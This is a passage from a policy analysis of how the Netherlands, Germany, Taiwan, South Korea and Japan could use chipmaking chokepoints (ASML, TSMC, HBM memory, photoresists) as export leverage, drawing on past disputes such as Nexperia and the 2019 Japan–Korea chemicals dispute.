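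| 2023 | 29% |
| 2024 | 40% (equipment only) |
| 2025 | 29.1% |
| January to September 2026 | 19% |

China's share of immersion machine sales rose even more steeply, from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. So ASML sold the most to China while the two governments were agreeing to restrict those sales.

### What former officials said about Dutch leverage

Dylan interviewed former senior Dutch and US officials about the 2022–2024 negotiations to find out whether ASML had given the Netherlands any leverage over the United States.

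There is a reasonable case that the Netherlands gained from its bargaining position with the United States. The American controls of October 2022 hurt American toolmakers first, especially Lam Research. They also addressed an old Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition machines were helping Chinese fabs manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, who ran US export controls, called them a "down payment" to show allies that Washington would bear some of the cost. The Dutch then took five months to turn the January 2023 deal into rules, and ASML kept selling to China for months after that. Even the American extension of October 2023 helped the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that it had no choice.

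The interviewees also credited the Dutch with more than ASML's monopoly. A small group of Dutch officials understood the technology well enough to argue with the Americans about details. These officials worked closely with ASML, sometimes joining the same calls, and Rutte took a personal interest.

Dylan nevertheless concludes that ASML alone gave the Dutch little leverage. The United States would not have adopted the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, so the controls were at most partly a concession. The two governments had agreed the timetable in January 2023, so the Dutch did not win the five-month wait by holding out. When the United States objected to the extra shipments, the Dutch government revoked the licences.

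The interviews also support the view that the Dutch would not have imposed the controls when they did without American pressure. They had good reasons to wait, since ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, and China was its largest market for immersion machines.

Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule against ASML from the start, and one former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". When Dylan asked former US officials why Washington had waited, none cited fear of Dutch retaliation. Their main answer was that the Biden administration valued its alliances and preferred to persuade allies. The worry about foreign redesigns was a lesser reason. Several officials thought, looking back, that they should have pushed harder or sooner.

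This is good evidence that the Americans were not worried about losing access to ASML. The company may still have influenced them, though. They needed Dutch cooperation in this dispute because ASML is Dutch, so the value they placed on the alliance is hard to separate from the value of the company.

The study covers a single case and probably had a small sample, since Dylan spent only a few weeks on the research and does not say how many people took part. Former officials may also remember their own side as more confident than it was. An administration that cared less about alliances might have used the foreign direct product rule immediately, or might have expected less cooperation from the Dutch and taken the risk of retaliation more seriously.

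The biggest limitation of the interviews is that the dispute was about sales to China. The Dutch wanted to protect a company's revenue, and threatening America's chip supply for that would have been reckless. The interviews can't show how American officials would respond to a Dutch government that feared for its country's survival.

### Nexperia and the Chinese response

The Netherlands took a bolder step in September 2025 against Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese electronics group Wingtech. Nexperia makes huge numbers of simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Dutch economics ministry feared that Wingtech would move Nexperia's technology and production to China. It barred Nexperia for a year from making significant changes to its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026).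 The ministry acted under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that lets ministers intervene to secure essential supplies in an emergency.

The Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that hears disputes about how companies are run, soon went further than the ministry. It suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed Wingtech's voting rights under independent management. It acted under company law, so its measures did not depend on the ministry's order.

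The independence of the Dutch decision is debatable. The United States had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024 and extended the restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries just before the ministry acted. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

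China responded in early October by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The restrictions were effective because about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments came from a single assembly and testing plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The chips are cheap, but a car can't leave the factory without them, and testing replacements takes time. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada, and other carmakers warned of shortages.

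After talks between the two governments, China allowed shipments to resume and the Netherlands suspended its order (Reuters, *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case*, 2026). The suspension came in November 2025, about seven weeks after the ministry issued the order. The court's measures stayed in place, however, and Wingtech did not get its voting rights back.

Nexperia has in practice split in two. Its Chinese units stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen in October 2025 and have since been finding Chinese wafer suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Headquarters is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the Chinese units. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries until 2029, which makes it much harder to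 settle the dispute by selling or dividing the Chinese business. Wingtech has also fared badly in the split, with sales in the first half of 2026 more than 90 per cent lower than a year earlier.

Wingtech and Nexperia are now suing each other. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan (more than $1 billion) from Nexperia and three of its executives. Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of setting up a competing supply chain. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. The court also allowed the officials it had appointed to look for outside investors. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling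 has no legal effect in China.

Nexperia illustrates the distinction that Liu and Turobov draw between a firm's headquarters and its production. The Dutch authorities could change who ran the company, but China could stop goods from leaving the factory. ASML is less exposed to this kind of retaliation because it assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands. But China hurt the Dutch and their trading partners without needing any hold over ASML, by withholding a cheap product they relied on. A government planning to restrict ASML's exports would have to expect something similar. Still, Wingtech remains shut out of the part of Nexperia that the Dutch wanted to protect.

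### The MATCH Act

By late 2026 the main threat to Dutch control over ASML's exports came from the US Congress. Members of both parties had introduced a bill in April to make allies match American restrictions on chipmaking tools. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would work as follows, in the version its sponsors introduced:

1. Within 60 days, the US government lists the equipment and the Chinese facilities that the Act covers.
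2. American diplomats try to persuade allied suppliers to ban sales of the listed equipment to China, and to refuse licences for selling to or servicing the listed facilities.
3. After 150 days, the US government certifies for each ally either that it has complied or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm American security. It can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. If diplomacy has failed, Washington imposes the restrictions itself, either on the machines directly or through essential components.
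5. It can lift them once the ally adopts equivalent rules, but has to bring them back if the ally later weakens those rules.

This would put into law much of what happened between 2023 and 2024, when the United States extended its rules to Dutch machines and the Dutch then adopted them. But American officials would have less freedom to be patient with an ally than they had then.

The servicing provision may matter more than the ban on new sales. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), Chinese memory makers have already bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but yields would begin to suffer after 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. The American Enterprise Institute's account of six-monthly maintenance suggests a faster decline, but even 12 to 18 months is sooner than the machines would become outdated. ASML's chief financial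 officer, Roger Dassen, said a full ban on servicing could reduce the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent.

Supporters of the bill argue that China will use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and eventually drive ASML out of the market. Opponents think the bill would speed this up. A lithography specialist quoted in Hindustan Times expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines, a Chinese company would hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. Chinese firms' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. China could also penalize ASML for complying with the bill, under decrees it adopted in 2026 against foreign companies that break contracts to follow foreign sanctions.

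The Dutch government prefers to judge licences case by case and objects mainly to Washington's claim to decide for it. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied Congress in June, which he acknowledged was unusual for a Dutch minister, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. In November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing that the Netherlands was trying to stop the bill. Soon afterwards the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that quotes Reuters. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also complained to Washington. France said that all EU instruments remained available, which would include the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU's law against economic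 pressure.

The bill still advanced. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last congressional leader to agree to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The negotiators had softened one provision so that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban. Dutch lobbying may have contributed to this change, though Japanese toolmakers benefit too.

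Some Dutch critics say their government has let the United States push it around for years while holding Europe's strongest geopolitical asset. The government has not publicly threatened to withhold EUV machines from American chipmakers. But making that threat to protect a fifth of ASML's sales would be strange, because the likely American response would endanger the rest. The outcome so far fits Dylan's conclusion, and it comes from a period when the American government cared much less about pleasing its allies.

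### What Germany could do alone

The MATCH Act could also affect Zeiss and Trumpf, according to UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов назвал законопроект США о чипах крайне неосторожным*, which relays a Politico report. Both companies are German, so Germany has some physical control over EUV production. Its legal control is much weaker, mainly because of how the European Union divides export controls.

The EU sets trade policy for all its members. Its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation lists civilian goods with military uses that need a licence to leave the Union, but national authorities decide on most individual licences. A member state can also control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights, as the Netherlands did with its immersion rules in 2023. EU sanctions against another country need the agreement of every member government. Šefčovič could therefore protest against the MATCH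 Act on behalf of the whole EU, but he could not grant or refuse ASML a licence.

The regulation also makes it easier to refuse exports to some countries than to others. Listed goods can normally go to the United States and a few other close partners under a standing EU-wide licence, while shipments to Taiwan or South Korea need a licence from the national government. The Dutch government could therefore refuse EUV machines for TSMC's fabs in Taiwan through its ordinary procedure, but would need another legal basis to stop machines going to Arizona. Blocking only the machines for Taiwan could still reduce the supply of chips to American AI companies, since most of their chips still come from there, but it would first harm Taiwan, which has done nothing to provoke the Dutch.

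Germany's problem is different because Zeiss's mirrors and Trumpf's lasers can reach ASML's production sites without leaving the EU, and most dual-use goods can move between member states without a licence. A government may require one if the goods will only pass through another member state on their way out of the EU, but not if a company there will process them first. Mirrors that ASML builds into a machine in Veldhoven would almost certainly count as processed.

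The German government would have to find another legal route. The EU treaties let a member restrict trade to protect public security, and German foreign-trade law allows the economics ministry to halt a specific transaction for up to six months. ASML or the Dutch government could challenge either measure in court, but ASML might run out of mirrors before the court ruled. Germany could probably disrupt EUV production for some months even if it lost the case.

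If Germany cut off supplies to ASML, it would find it hard to target one chipmaker, because a shortage of mirrors would delay machines for TSMC, Samsung and Intel alike. The Dutch government, by contrast, can refuse a licence for one customer and approve the next. A cutoff would also hurt German industry. Zeiss and Trumpf have no other customer for their EUV parts, and ASML owns almost a quarter of Zeiss's semiconductor business. Even one cutoff would give ASML a strong reason to pay for a second source of mirrors, however long that took.

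Germany's other holdings in the chip industry are not much easier to use as leverage. Siemens runs its chip-design software business from Oregon, and when the United States restricted sales of such software to China for several weeks in 2025, the restrictions applied to Siemens as well as its American rivals. Germany has more direct authority over the purified silicon it sells to China, because the silicon leaves the EU from Germany. Withholding it would affect China's whole chip industry, including the makers of ordinary chips for cars and appliances. German carmakers have already seen how Beijing responds to that kind of pressure.

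If Germany wanted to influence who gets EUV machines, it would therefore do better to reach an agreement with the Dutch government. The Dutch would decide which licences to refuse, and Germany could ensure that Zeiss and Trumpf did not help anyone else replace ASML.

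## Taiwan, South Korea and Japan: fabrication, memory and materials

If the Netherlands withheld lithography machines, it would mostly delay the next fab, and the effect can take more than a year to reach a data centre. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply finished processors, memory and the chemicals that keep fabs running. The AI industry needs these continuously, so a cut-off by any of the three would hurt sooner. But all three are close to China and rely on American military support, so they would also have more to fear from the response than the Netherlands would.

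### Taiwan

TSMC's customers have almost no alternative supplier. Its nearest rival, Samsung, has only about 6 per cent of the contract market. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* reports that Samsung's yields (the share of chips that work) are too low for it to take on large orders for the most advanced chips, and that Intel's newest process will not reach normal yields until 2027. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Samsung and Intel both brought out 2-nanometre products early in 2026, months before TSMC's first was due. These were processors for phones and laptops. AI processors are much larger, so a single defect is more likely to ruin one.

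Buying a different kind of processor would not end a buyer's dependence on TSMC. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that nearly all designers of data-centre CPUs are TSMC customers, whichever instruction set they use (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He also said a new generation of chips now takes five to seven years to develop and bring into volume production. TSMC has an interest in making its lead sound impossible to close, but Intel's and Samsung's trouble with yields supports the claim. In packaging, TSMC aims for CoWoS capacity of 125,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC. Intel sells a competing method called EMIB, but Wei says most customers still prefer CoWoS.

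The Taiwanese government has clear legal power over exports. Exporters need a permit to ship "strategic high-tech commodities", and the government keeps a list of foreign organisations that require special care. In June 2025 it added 601 names, including Huawei and SMIC, so Taiwanese firms now need a permit to send either company any controlled item, according to MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025).

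TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) reports that Taiwanese suppliers expected the listing to have hardly any effect, because they had already pulled back from Huawei and SMIC. TSMC had stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, after the United States extended its own rules to foreign foundries. The ministry mainly follows the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). The listing made Taiwan formally responsible for a restriction that largely existed already, as the later Dutch rules on older lithography machines did for the Netherlands.

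Taiwan has used chip exports as leverage on its own initiative only once, against South Africa. The South African government had told Taiwan to move its de facto embassy from Pretoria, the capital, to Johannesburg, and had renamed it a commercial office. Taiwan blamed Chinese pressure and warned in July 2025 that it might restrict chip exports (Taipei Times, 2025). On 23 September it announced that exporters would need approval to send South Africa 47 semiconductor products (O'Kane, 2025, *Taiwan pauses proposed South Africa export controls*). The rule was due to take effect after 60 days, but Taiwan suspended it two days after the announcement.

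The foreign ministry's explanation was that South Africa had asked for talks. Another reason may be that Taiwanese officials reportedly worried that political interference would damage confidence in TSMC, according to African Business' *Taiwan hits South Africa with chip export controls* (2025). South Africa had pointed out in reply that it supplies palladium and related metals to the chip industry, according to *Taiwan starts weaponizing chip access*, and China accused Taiwan of destabilising global supply chains. The dispute concerned exports worth about $4 million a year, according to Daily Investor's *Taiwan walks back restrictions on South Africa*.

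Two days of pressure brought an offer to negotiate. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said in November 2025 that chip controls were still an option, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025). But Taiwan hesitated to withhold $4 million of goods from South Africa, and would presumably find it much harder to withhold tens of billions of dollars' worth from the United States. The 60-day notice would also be a serious weakness against a bigger target, because buyers could use it to stock up.

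Without such a warning, a Taiwanese export ban would hurt within weeks. An advanced wafer spends around three months in the fab before packaging, and the ban would trap unfinished chips in Taiwan too. TSMC held 87 days of inventory at the end of June 2026, much of it probably unfinished. American companies would have only the chips they had already received, plus whatever plants in Arizona could finish. Data centres would keep running, but their owners could not expand them as planned. By the earlier calculation, a year without deliveries would set them back by about a year.

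The cost to Taiwan would be enormous. TSMC took in $40.2 billion that quarter, about two-thirds of it from high-performance computing, which includes AI. Most of its customers are American.

### Keeping technology at home, and moving it to Arizona

The government also restricts which technology TSMC may use abroad. In November 2024 the economics minister, J.W. Kuo, told legislators that TSMC could not yet make 2-nanometre chips overseas, according to Taipei Times (2024). In 2025 an amendment to the Industrial Innovation Act strengthened that power. Its Article 22 requires companies to get approval for large foreign investments and allows the ministry to attach conditions on grounds of national security or economic development, according to heise online's *Now official*.

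Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed that the government would use the article to apply an "N-1" rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. The rule requires plants abroad to stay at least one generation behind the newest one in production in Taiwan. Officials have since considered a stricter "N-2" rule. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* estimates that the N-2 rule could keep foreign plants two to four years behind, depending on how one counts generations.

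The N-1 rule has probably not delayed TSMC much so far. Taiwan has been making 2-nanometre chips since late 2025, so the rule lets TSMC make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona, which it plans to do from the third quarter of 2027. Its next full generation, A14, is due in Taiwan in 2028, which would allow 2-nanometre production to move abroad at about the time the third Arizona fab is expected to start contributing. An N-2 rule might force TSMC to change its plans. But officials have shown little sign of wanting to obstruct the company, and in July 2026 they approved another $20 billion for its Arizona subsidiary (Han, 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*).

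The United States has pushed hard for this move. In the trade deal of January 2026, Taiwanese companies undertook to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan sign agreement on trade investment* (2026). In return, Washington capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent, down from 20 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). It also promised Taiwan preferential treatment in any semiconductor tariffs under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds (USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* repeats the promise). According to the Commerce Department's summary, a firm building an American plant may import two and a half times the plant's planned capacity free of those tariffs, and one and a half times once the plant is finished, so a company that builds more capacity in America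 can import more from Taiwan tariff-free.

Taiwan's chips probably helped it get these terms, since few other exporters had anything comparable to offer. But in exchange, Taiwan helped the United States become less dependent on it. Cheng Li-chiun, the vice premier, denied this and called the deal an extension of Taiwan's industry, not a relocation, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). TSMC's construction plans give her some support, since the company expects to open 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to 聯合新聞網.

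The United States, however, needs to replace only enough of Taiwan's output to supply its leading AI developers and its armed forces, and it is getting closer. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips, workers are installing machines in the second, the third should receive its machines in September 2027, and workers are preparing the site of the fourth, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) and an October update in 聯合新聞網. *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the company is also looking at a site in Texas.

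In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) doubted that the United States could become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, because research and much of the packaging would remain on the island. That still looks reasonable, although TSMC has since expanded its American plans and brought its second fab there forward a little. Taiwan's hold on the United States is therefore at its strongest now and will probably weaken from around the end of the decade.

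### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese see TSMC as protection. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" around 2000 for the idea that Taiwan's chip industry makes a Chinese attack less likely. The argument is that China buys huge numbers of Taiwanese chips and would lose them in a war, since it could not expect to capture the fabs in working order or run them without foreign suppliers. The United States also needs the chips, which gives it a reason to defend the island apart from democracy or treaties.

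Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who work at two Washington research centres, think that AI could turn this logic around. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The American lead in AI rests largely on processors from Taiwan.
2. US export controls have cut China off from the best of these processors, so China would lose less than before if production stopped.
3. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, stopping the supply would be one way to prevent it.
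4. The move to Arizona will make this less effective every year, which is a reason to act soon.

They avoid predicting an invasion. China's claim to Taiwan is political and long predates AI. China's economy is fragile, and recent corruption cases have raised doubts about whether its army is ready. Beijing may also think American talk of artificial general intelligence is hype.

The second step is weaker than when they wrote, because Washington has since licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. China still depends on Taiwan for many ordinary chips that US rules do not restrict, and it would lose far more than its chip supply in a war. The third step depends on what a handful of leaders believe about AI, and outsiders have little evidence of that. But the argument holds even if an attack is unlikely, as long as chips add to China's reasons for one, which they might in a crisis over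 superintelligence.

Moving chip production to America would give the United States less reason to fight for Taiwan and China less to gain by attacking it. Nobody can say with much confidence which effect would be larger.

The silicon shield is a serious obstacle for a Taiwanese government that wants to slow down American AI. A ban on chip sales to the United States would remove one of China's possible motives for war, but it would also antagonise the only country likely to help Taiwan fight one. Washington could respond simply by delaying weapons. Daily Investor reported that it did so in September 2025, when it declined to approve a package worth more than $400 million.

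China has already banned some Taiwanese fruit and fish and, in 2022, stopped selling Taiwan natural sand. It could go much further and blockade the island. That would stop the fabs as surely as an export ban would, because Taiwan imports over 95 per cent of its energy and normally stores less than two weeks' supply of the natural gas that generates about half its electricity.

### South Korea

South Korea's strongest position is in high-bandwidth memory, where SK hynix and Samsung probably have about 85 per cent of the market. Whether that amounts to a chokepoint depends on how much Micron, their only large rival, could increase production if the two Korean firms stopped selling.

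Memory has been scarce since late 2025, largely because of AI. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips takes roughly three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same capacity, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and computers. A new memory fab takes at least two years to build. SK hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. By July 2026 the shortage was affecting TSMC, which told investors that rising component prices were hurting demand for cheaper consumer goods.

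While the shortage lasts, no other supplier has spare capacity and buyers struggle to stockpile, so a South Korean cut-off would probably start to delay new accelerators within a few weeks or months. But the shortage also makes a cut-off more expensive for South Korea, whose firms would lose sales at unusually high prices. Both effects should fade as new fabs open, including Micron's in the United States.

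Much of the HBM goes to Taiwan, where TSMC packages it with processors for Nvidia and others. To deprive American AI companies of it, the South Korean government would have to stop shipments to Taiwan, which would hurt TSMC first. TSMC could respond by withholding the base die, the chip at the bottom of the stack, which it makes for SK hynix's newest HBM, though Samsung makes its own.

South Korea's legal power to restrict memory exports is less clear than Taiwan's or Japan's power over their own key exports. The Foreign Trade Act requires a licence for strategic goods, but South Korea bases its list of these goods on international lists that were not written with memory chips in mind. To restrict HBM, the government would probably have to add it to the list or use the act's emergency powers, which let the trade minister restrict trade in wartime or with a country that puts unfair burdens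 on South Korean commerce. A separate law on industrial technology lets the government stop companies from taking advanced memory know-how abroad. None of this would be hard for a determined government, but South Korea has never tried anything like it against a major customer.

South Korea's record suggests caution. In 2022 it restricted exports to Russia after the United States announced sweeping controls, and so won an exemption from the American rules. In 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, and Washington reportedly asked Seoul to make sure that Samsung and SK hynix did not fill the gap. Seoul avoided a clear commitment, which fits the delaying and hedging that Tran describes. American rules have blocked HBM sales to China since December 2024, including sales by the Korean firms, so South Korea has none left to withhold. It could still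 restrict ordinary memory, but that would help CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, win customers.

Both superpowers could retaliate through the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK hynix, two of South Korea's largest companies. Samsung makes a large share of its flash memory, the kind that stores data, in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes a large share of its ordinary memory in Wuxi. These plants need American tools and spare parts, which they had standing permission to import until the end of 2025. The US government then replaced that permission with one-year licences, so it can decide each year whether the companies may maintain their factories. Beijing could stop the factories' exports, as it did with Nexperia's. The factories do not make HBM, but losing them would cost both companies a great deal.

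China has punished South Korea before. When Seoul agreed to host an American missile-defence system in 2016, Chinese authorities closed most of the Lotte group's supermarkets in China, because Lotte had provided the land, and stopped group tours to South Korea. The losses ran to billions of dollars, but South Korea kept the system.

The United States could do even more damage. It keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea, which faces a nuclear-armed North Korea and relies on American extended deterrence. In January 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened memory makers with a 100 per cent tariff unless they built in America. A South Korean government that cut off American AI companies would be risking its security, its car exports and its factories in China. It might do so if it believed that superintelligence was an immediate threat to the country's survival, but it is hard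 to imagine it doing so for any lesser reason.

### Japan

Japanese firms lead in dozens of materials and tools, though none is as dominant as ASML or TSMC. *Beyond ASML* (Yadav and Advani, 2026) names JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo as the companies that together dominate photoresists. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO make about half of the world's silicon wafers. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that spread photoresist over the wafer and develop it after exposure, and every EUV production line needs one. Lasertec is the only supplier of machines that use EUV light to inspect masks, the templates for the circuit pattern. Ajinomoto makes the insulating film inside most advanced chip packages.

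Liu and Turobov's survey also finds Japan in many layers of the AI supply chain, but in fairly few elements of each. They find that Japanese policy documents emphasise equipment, which is understandable because the machines are expensive and well known, but restricting the supply of materials would take effect sooner.

Photoresist spoils within months even in cold storage, so fabs can't keep years of it in reserve. They also can't easily switch to a substitute. In early 2019 a bad batch of photoresist forced TSMC to scrap so many wafers that it lost about $550 million in revenue for the quarter. If Japanese supplies of photoresist stopped completely, advanced fabs would probably start to close within one to three months. Wafers are easier to store. After the March 2011 earthquake shut plants that made about a quarter of the world's wafers, most chipmakers relied on their stocks until production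 resumed.

Japan has strong legal power over exports. The economy ministry, METI, licenses them under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and its control list already includes the most advanced photoresists. The state also has power over JSR through a government-backed fund that bought the company in 2024. The main limit on Japan's power is that several Japanese suppliers have plants in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Europe, where other governments could tell them to keep producing.

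### The chemicals dispute of 2019

Of the three, only Japan has used chip supplies against a major chipmaking country for years. On 1 July 2019 METI announced tighter controls on three chemicals bound for South Korea: photoresists for EUV, hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers, and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens. Until then, one bulk licence could cover three years of a Japanese exporter's shipments. From 4 July exporters had to apply for a licence for each contract, and METI could take about 90 days to decide. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners.

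METI justified the controls by saying that South Korea managed sensitive goods carelessly and that trust between the two governments had broken down. Most observers thought Japan was retaliating for a ruling by South Korea's Supreme Court, which in late 2018 had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had used as forced labour during the Second World War. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. Its ministers denied that the controls were retaliation, although the trade minister, Seko Hiroshige, mentioned the labour dispute when he explained why trust had broken down.

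South Korea looked vulnerable. In the first five months of 2019 it had bought more than 90 per cent of its photoresist and fluorinated polyimide from Japan, and 44 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride. Samsung's vice chairman flew to Tokyo within days to look for supplies. Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero in August.

Yet the chip factories kept running, because they had some stock and Japan began to approve shipments of photoresist in August and hydrogen fluoride a few weeks later. A full embargo would have been much more damaging, and it would also have hurt Japanese electronics firms that bought Korean memory.

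South Korean companies used the time to find substitutes, with generous help from their government. The result, which Liu describes as decoupling, varied a great deal by chemical. Hydrogen fluoride was the easiest to replace. The Korean firm Soulbrain expanded its production of the liquid, and SK Materials began making the gas. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42 per cent in 2018 to about 8 per cent in 2022, according to Korean trade figures. Its share of photoresist imports fell only from about 93 per cent to 77 per cent.

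Even that smaller fall overstates South Korea's independence from Japanese companies. Some of the replacement photoresist came from Belgium, where Japan's JSR had a joint venture. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo expanded its plant in South Korea, and the American firm DuPont agreed to build one there. A Korean company, Dongjin Semichem, did develop its own EUV photoresist, which Samsung reportedly approved at the end of 2021. The Japanese government therefore lost some control over photoresist, while Japanese firms lost much less of the market. By contrast, the hydrogen fluoride makers Stella Chemifa and Morita, which had done nothing to cause the dispute, lost Korean business that they never fully got back.

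South Korea retaliated in other fields. It took Japan off its own list of trusted partners, complained to the World Trade Organization, and nearly ended an agreement to share military intelligence, which alarmed the United States. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer and clothes and trips to Japan. Japan eased the rule on photoresist in December 2019 but kept its other export controls.

The dispute ended more than three years later. In March 2023 the new South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, announced that a Korean foundation would pay the victims in place of the Japanese companies, and ten days later he met the Japanese prime minister in Tokyo. Japan lifted the controls on the three chemicals that month, South Korea dropped its complaint, and by July each country had put the other back on its trusted list.

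On paper, Japan got much of what it wanted. But little of this was due to the controls, which had failed to move the previous government, and South Korean industry had largely adapted to them by 2023. Yoon had campaigned on better relations with Japan and wanted its help against North Korea. Japan's demand was also poorly suited to this kind of pressure. The previous government argued that it could not overrule the country's courts, so it would have struggled to comply even if the controls had badly frightened it. A threat to withhold chips from a superpower would work better if the superpower's government could meet the demand by itself.

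### Japan's tool controls and China's countermeasures

Japan's next large restriction was on tools, and this time it acted with the United States and the Netherlands. In July 2023 it began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, lithography, etching and inspection. The rule did not mention China, but China was not among the 42 friendly countries and territories for which exporters could use simpler procedures.

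The rule had little immediate effect. Chinese fabs bought more of the older Japanese tools it did not cover, and by early 2024 about half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment were going to China. Like ASML's sales figures, this shows that a government can restrict the best machines and still allow a lot of trade. It also shows how much Japan would lose in sales if it went further. In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly warned that China could cut off Japan's supply of critical minerals if Japan tightened its limits on sales and servicing, and Toyota was among the companies worried about this.

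Japan had reason to take such warnings seriously. In 2010, after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands, shipments of Chinese rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) stopped for about two months. Over the following years, Japan paid for a mine in Australia and found ways to use less of these metals, but it still buys most of its rare earths from China. Japan has now been on both sides of this kind of dispute, and each time the target found alternatives for some of what it needed but stayed dependent for the rest.

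China put pressure on Japan again after Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae said in November 2025 that an attack on Taiwan could justify Japanese military action. In January 2026 Beijing banned exports of goods with military uses to any Japanese buyer that might strengthen the country's armed forces. The wording was vague enough to frighten ordinary manufacturers. Beijing also opened an anti-dumping case against Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use. Although China took these measures over Taiwan rather than chip controls, they are a fair guide to how it would respond if Japan stopped selling it photoresist.

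Japan has much the same problem as South Korea in resisting the United States. It hosts more American troops than any other country and sells many cars to America. Japanese toolmakers are exempt from some of the American rules that apply to foreign equipment, and Washington could end that exemption. But Japan is richer than South Korea, has no land border with an enemy, and depends less on factories in China, so it could probably resist American pressure for longer.

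### How the three compare

The ratings below are judgements about a sudden cut-off aimed at American AI developers, with differences for China noted where they matter. A high rating counts in a state's favour in every row except exposure to retaliation, where it counts against the state.

| | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | **High.** No other foundry could take over TSMC's work on AI processors, though Arizona will reduce the dependence on Taiwan itself. | **High for now.** Two firms make most HBM and Micron has no spare capacity; this will weaken when the shortage ends. | **High.** Photoresists and some tools have few substitutes, but others, such as hydrogen fluoride, proved replaceable. |
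| Legal power | **High on the island.** Taiwan can require export permits and set conditions on foreign investment, but cannot make Arizona stop. | **Medium.** The government could probably restrict HBM, but would need to extend its list or use emergency powers. | **High.** Advanced photoresists are already under licence, and Japan has tightened such licences before; plants abroad are the main gap. |
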